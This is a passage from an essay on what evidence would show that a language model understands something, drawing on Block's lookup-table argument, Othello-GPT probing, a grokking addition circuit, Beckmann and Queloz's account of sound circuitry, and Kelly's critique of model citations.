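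The model can have this information before anyone asks for it, just as people know their phone numbers while thinking about something else. Global availability should therefore depend on what the model can do with the information when a task requires it. By that standard, the line length is available to the whole model.

But the state that guides the line breaks could still be subdoxastic. When asked for the length, the model might copy the count from that state into the J-space, or it might count the characters again by a separate process. People can learn a rule of their own grammar in the second way, by studying which sentences sound right to them, and the stored rule remains as isolated as before. Researchers could test which process the model uses by altering the line-break state and checking whether the reported length changes too.

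## What evidence would show that the model understands?

Teachers usually find out whether a pupil understands fractions by setting problems and asking for explanations, without looking inside the pupil's head. Language models can be given the same kind of test, but in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that good answers can't by themselves show that something is intelligent, because a machine could look them up.

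Block imagined a judge having an hour-long typed conversation with a machine. Programmers have stored in the machine every sensible conversation that would fit into the hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and prints the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

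Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table of prewritten conversations. If the judge could sensibly type any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns, the programmers would have to write 10⁶⁰ conversations. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was attacking the view that intelligence consists in giving sensible responses. No real model has room for such a table, so good answers to varied new questions are strong evidence that a model isn't just looking them up.

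Good answers are weaker evidence that a model isn't using shortcuts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive. The model was reliable, but it relied partly on actors' names, which happened to correlate with good or bad reviews in the training data. Replacing one actor's name with another often reversed its judgment.

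Wrong answers can also mislead us about what a model understands. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports that GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but tried to rhyme "out" with "soft" when completing such a poem. Asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly said no. The paper calls this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. That seems too harsh, since the model could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake, though it failed to use the scheme when writing.

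### Capability and understanding

Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it tried. One bad poem is weak evidence that GPT-4o can't write ABAB verse, because it might usually succeed, or a clearer prompt might get it to attempt the task properly. But Block's machine would reliably succeed at conversation, so understanding must require more than having a capability.

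*Map Users and Mapmakers*, by Yiling Wu, adds that a claim about a capacity should specify who or what has it, when, for which tasks, and with what inputs and resources. "The model can multiply" might be true when the model writes out its working but false when it has to answer immediately. It might also be true only of the model together with a calculator.

Users often need to know more than a model's past performance. Suppose a model has scored 95 percent on a test of medical diagnosis, and a doctor asks it about a puzzling patient. The doctor would like to know how it did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the disease, which the doctor doesn't yet know. Evidence about how the model reaches its diagnoses could help in a way that more test scores couldn't.

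### Three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each requiring a different kind of organisation inside the model.

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. It requires a feature that many descriptions of the thing activate and that the model uses to produce its output, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.
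- State-of-the-world understanding connects things as facts do. For fixed facts it requires learned connections between features, such as one from Marie Curie to physicist. For a changing situation it requires a record that the model updates as it reads.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. It requires a circuit that works out the answers, including answers that weren't in the training data.

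Some general procedures don't belong in the top tier. Many language models have a circuit that completes "Michael" with "Jordan" if "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in the text. The circuit works for any pair of words, even random ones, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

The lowest tier requires little more than a representation that the model uses, so someone who thinks having a concept takes more will object to calling this "understanding". The higher tiers are harder to dismiss this way, and researchers have studied an example of each in detail.

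### A network that keeps track of a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show what colour each disc is now.

Kenneth Li and others trained a model based on GPT-2, called Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it reliably continued games with legal moves, even when the training data left out every game with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games. The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes did badly, but more powerful ones had error rates as low as 1.7 percent.

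A sceptic could reply that the concept came from the probes and not from the model. Someone who knows enough about weather can find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, even if no variable in the model stands for a jet stream. Nobody would conclude from this that the climate model understands jet streams.

Neel Nanda and others weakened this objection by asking the probes a different question. Instead of whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes could now read the board almost perfectly. A little arithmetic shows why the wording could matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then:

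colour = *m* × *p*, where 1 means black and −1 means white

No weighted sum of *m* and *p* separates black from white, so a linear probe for colour could fail even if the network stored both values perfectly.

Interventions provided stronger evidence. When researchers changed the record of a disc from one colour to the other, or erased a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no ordinary game could produce. The record therefore guides the model's choice of moves.

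The directions for neighbouring squares also lie close together in the model's activation space, so a plot of them looks roughly like the board. This is weaker evidence, because Li's group found a fainter version of the pattern with probes trained on random transformations of the moves, and nobody has shown that the model uses the arrangement.

Nanda's group later found that the model seemed to rely less on its board record near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler methods then work well enough. Other later work found many narrow rules inside the model. One updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other components track how far the game has gone and favour edge squares late on. Narrow rules for updating squares may just be how the model maintains its board record. But favouring edge squares because the game is nearly over bypasses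 that record, and a model that did only this wouldn't be tracking the game.

Keeping track of the board is also much less than understanding Othello. Li's group trained one version of the model on random legal moves and another on championship games. In the first version, only the squares that made the move legal affected the model's top choice, while in the second, distant squares also affected it, as they do for expert players. Nothing in random games would teach a network which player is winning or why corners are valuable. The evidence supports a claim about understanding the state of the game, and Beckmann and Queloz claim no more than that.

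### A network that learned to add

Nanda and others also studied a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping back to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got these right but did badly on the rest, so it had apparently memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

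Inside, the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a circle where each step is *w* = 2π*k*/113, the number *a* has the angle *wa*. The network can add two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The circle wraps around, so 126 lands at the same point as 13 and the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

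With one slow circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well as the answer itself. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five circles that turn at different speeds. Even two circles help a lot, as this calculation for 55 + 71 shows. The speeds, *k* = 1 and *k* = 40, are only for illustration.

| Possible answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
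| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.91 |
| 78 | −0.89 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

The slow circle barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the fast one barely distinguishes 13 from 78. Together they rule out 14 and 78, and the numbers hardest to distinguish from 13 are then 10 and 16. Adding more circles makes 13 easier to distinguish from those too.

At various points in training, the researchers ablated this circuit to measure what memorisation could do alone, and ablated everything else to measure what the circuit could do alone. The circuit had formed before the network's accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came when a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. For a while, then, the network contained a general method for adding but still gave wrong answers to new sums.

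This is a very clear case of a network replacing memorised facts with a rule. Beckmann and Queloz say the circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for understanding why something is so. That claim is less convincing, because the network can't do anything with a sum except output it. A claim about the circuit extends more easily to the whole network here than it would in a chatbot, because adding is all this network does.

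Similar methods exist in general-purpose models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* reports a 2026 finding that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month is eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6, and later layers turn 14 into February. Here the model uses one method for several kinds of question, which the addition network could not have shown.

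### Using a map and making one

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu argues that even if a model has a real representation of a world or principle and uses it perfectly, it doesn't follow that the model can learn others. Someone who reads that a model "has a world model" or "learned the principle" may expect it to have that ability.

Two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both can identify which places connect and find the shortest route between any two, including routes nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports covering all 15 possible connections among six places in another region. One system uses the reports to draw a new map, but the other can't and is left with only its old one. Questions about the original region couldn't have revealed this difference, because both systems answer them all correctly.

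Wu's table lists five kinds of achievement, with what each one supports and what it leaves open.

| What researchers have established | What this supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations and uses it | Recognising it in similar presentations | Learning new distinctions from fresh evidence |
| The system applies a rule or structure by a method that researchers know to be correct | Answering new questions in the same domain | Discovering the rule or structure |
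| The system repeatedly learns rules from complete descriptions | Learning and applying rules that someone describes | Learning them from examples |
| The system repeatedly learns from examples that are enough to identify the rule | Learning similar rules from such examples | Choosing which examples to look for |
| The system keeps and reuses what it learned after an interruption | Doing so after similar interruptions | Keeping more, or for longer |

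The rows describe separate abilities rather than successive stages. A system might keep a map for years without being able to make one, or make excellent maps but lose them whenever its memory is cleared. A system that can learn from examples may also choose them badly, for instance by asking about the same object every time.

Researchers can use the table to credit a system with understanding as well as to withhold that credit. If they know that a system finds routes by a method that works on any accurate map, they can trust routes they have never tested. Othello-GPT and the addition network belong in the second row. A chatbot that plays a new game after reading the rules belongs in the third, and one that works out the rules by watching belongs in the fourth.

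Evidence for the fourth row can come from ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Some entrants for the 2024 ARC Prize had a model propose short programs, which other software checked against the examples. Wu points out that the model and software solve such puzzles together, so their success doesn't show that the model could have done all of it alone.

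The objection doesn't show that any actual model is unable to learn new representations, and Wu doesn't claim that it does. Understanding something also probably doesn't require being able to learn similar things. A taxi driver who could no longer learn new cities would still understand how the streets connect in the city they already knew. The objection works best against people who conclude that a model could come to understand any game because it understands Othello.

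### Sound circuitry

Beckmann and Queloz were uneasy about their own examples because language models often combine good methods with shallow ones, which they thought undermined the trust we normally place in someone who understands. In September 2026 they revised their account in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the source of the comparison between a transformer and a relay jury. No juror sees the whole case and there is no chairperson, so no single juror understands it, although the jury might still reach a well-founded verdict.

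They argue that we look for such a juror because human abilities tend to go together. A person who can explain long division can usually also do it and spot mistakes in it, so we credit all three to a single understanding. In a language model, these abilities may depend on separate mechanisms. States that serve many tasks, such as those in the J-space, may connect some of them, but researchers have to check each case.

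Looking for a single source of understanding leads to two errors. If researchers find a good circuit for a task but it is inactive on some inputs, they might conclude that the model doesn't understand those cases, even though another good circuit may be handling them. If they find that the model uses a crude rule of thumb, they might conclude that it doesn't understand the task, even though the rule may be one part of a method that works well as a whole, like the rough estimate that helps Claude add 36 and 59 to get 95.

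Beckmann and Queloz now say that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if sound circuitry is correctly recruited for that case and controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the degree that its states reliably correspond to the things and relationships relevant to the task, and its operations use this correspondence to get correct answers. Block's table isn't sound, because it contains only finished conversations.

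A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to showing understanding. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found that features for her symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that these activated features for its other signs. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which would fit a problem with the bile ducts. This is good evidence that its answer depended on the diagnosis, at least for this patient.

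### Testing the conditions

A model that predicts taxi routes shows why the conditions need separate tests. Keyon Vafa and others trained it on the turns taxis took through Manhattan. It almost always produced legal turns, but some of them implied streets that couldn't exist. When the researchers forced it to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time, it did much worse. They concluded that it was very far from recovering the true street map.

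Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map in the model's activations. The model used this map and located itself correctly on the kind of trip it had trained on. On detours and on trips twice as long, its position signal was too weak, so noise sometimes activated the wrong intersection. If this diagnosis is right, strengthening that signal should reduce the illegal turns.

Researchers can test whether a model has any sound circuitry by looking for the domain's structure in its activations. Earlier cases have shown that decoding this structure isn't enough. Researchers should also alter one part of it, such as a single street on the map, and check that only the routes affected by that street change.

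Testing for recruitment requires recording the network's activity over a wide range of inputs. Llama 3, for example, does some arithmetic with rules that become active only for certain ranges of numbers, so a test within one range could make those rules look more general than they are.

A mechanism has control if it determines the model's answer when other mechanisms would produce different ones. Some language models have a circuit that detects whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms respond to whether its statements are believable, so the models are less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. On a bracket-balancing task, a model already had reliable mechanisms, but others were overriding them. When researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 percent.

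A model may also fail because it has to answer at once, without the extra computation that writing out intermediate steps would give it. Any claim that a model understands has to specify the range of cases it covers. Researchers can explore that range with unfamiliar examples, rewordings that shouldn't change the model's answers, and small factual changes that should.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its hold, meaning how reliably the model uses that circuitry. Poor results could come from a lack of either, and we often can't tell which from behaviour alone. In one study, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the earlier version it came from. The earlier version already contained activity patterns for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. A simple program that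 chose the next move and adjusted the earlier version's activations to match closed most of the performance gap, which shows that the earlier version lacked hold more than depth.

Nobody can run all these tests on every task for a large model. Beckmann and Queloz reply that partial evidence is still useful, and that a user usually needs to know about only one kind of task. This seems right, but it means the claim that "the model understands medicine" will nearly always go further than the evidence.

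A pocket calculator is a more awkward case for the definition. Its states correspond to numbers, its operations add them correctly, and the result controls the display, so by this standard it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could accept this, because their concept is meant to tell us when to trust an output, and we do trust calculators with sums. But then someone can agree that a model has sound circuitry for diagnosis and still deny that it understands disease in the ordinary sense.

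They argue that people can't avoid the concept of understanding by avoiding the word. A doctor who refuses to talk about understanding still has to separate answers that reflect how a disease works from answers that only sound medical. Any vocabulary that does this, they say, brings back the concept under another name. The calculator example suggests that it may bring back only part of the concept, namely reliability that comes from the right kind of process.

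### Answers without evidence behind them

A historian who cites a book has normally read it and judged that it supports the claim. In *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* (2026), Kelly argues that a language model can't do this by itself, however accurate it becomes. Training compresses text by keeping what recurs, such as what citations look like and where they appear. The link between a particular citation and what its source shows doesn't recur, so compression doesn't preserve it. Kelly says that when a model writes "Smith (2019)", it is producing a likely continuation, not pointing to a source.

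In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly accepts the findings about features and circuits, and says that calling a language model a pattern-matcher oversimplifies it, like calling a river "just gravity acting on water". But Kelly objects that a model's outputs, which he calls "epistemically ambiguous artifacts", look like knowledge without the connection to evidence that normally supports it.

The argument seems right about obscure sources but less convincing about famous ones. Thousands of texts explain what Darwin argued in *On the Origin of Species*, so the connection between the book and its argument recurs, and a model can learn it. Kelly would answer that the model still has no path back to the book. But many people who understand natural selection have never read Darwin and can't remember where they learned about it. Understanding therefore shouldn't require a recoverable path to the evidence,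 though it is reasonable to require one of a citation.

Some answers also depend on evidence in the prompt. In the preeclampsia case, Claude may have no link to the studies that established what the condition is, but its answer did depend on the evidence about the patient. In the addition network, the calculation that produces the answer also justifies it. So it is too strong to say that a model's outputs never result from following the relevant evidence or reasoning.

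Kelly considers another reply, that many systems now search for documents before they answer. Kelly says that search is a separate mechanism, so adding it changes the system but not what the model does by itself. As with the systems reply to Searle, it then matters whether we mean the model or the whole system, because a model that can't trace its claims to sources may be part of a larger system that can.

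Adding a search tool doesn't guarantee that a model's answers come from the documents it finds, because the model might find the right document and then answer from what it learned in training. Researchers can test for this by reversing the document's main finding and asking the same question again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't base it on the document, even if the system cites that document.
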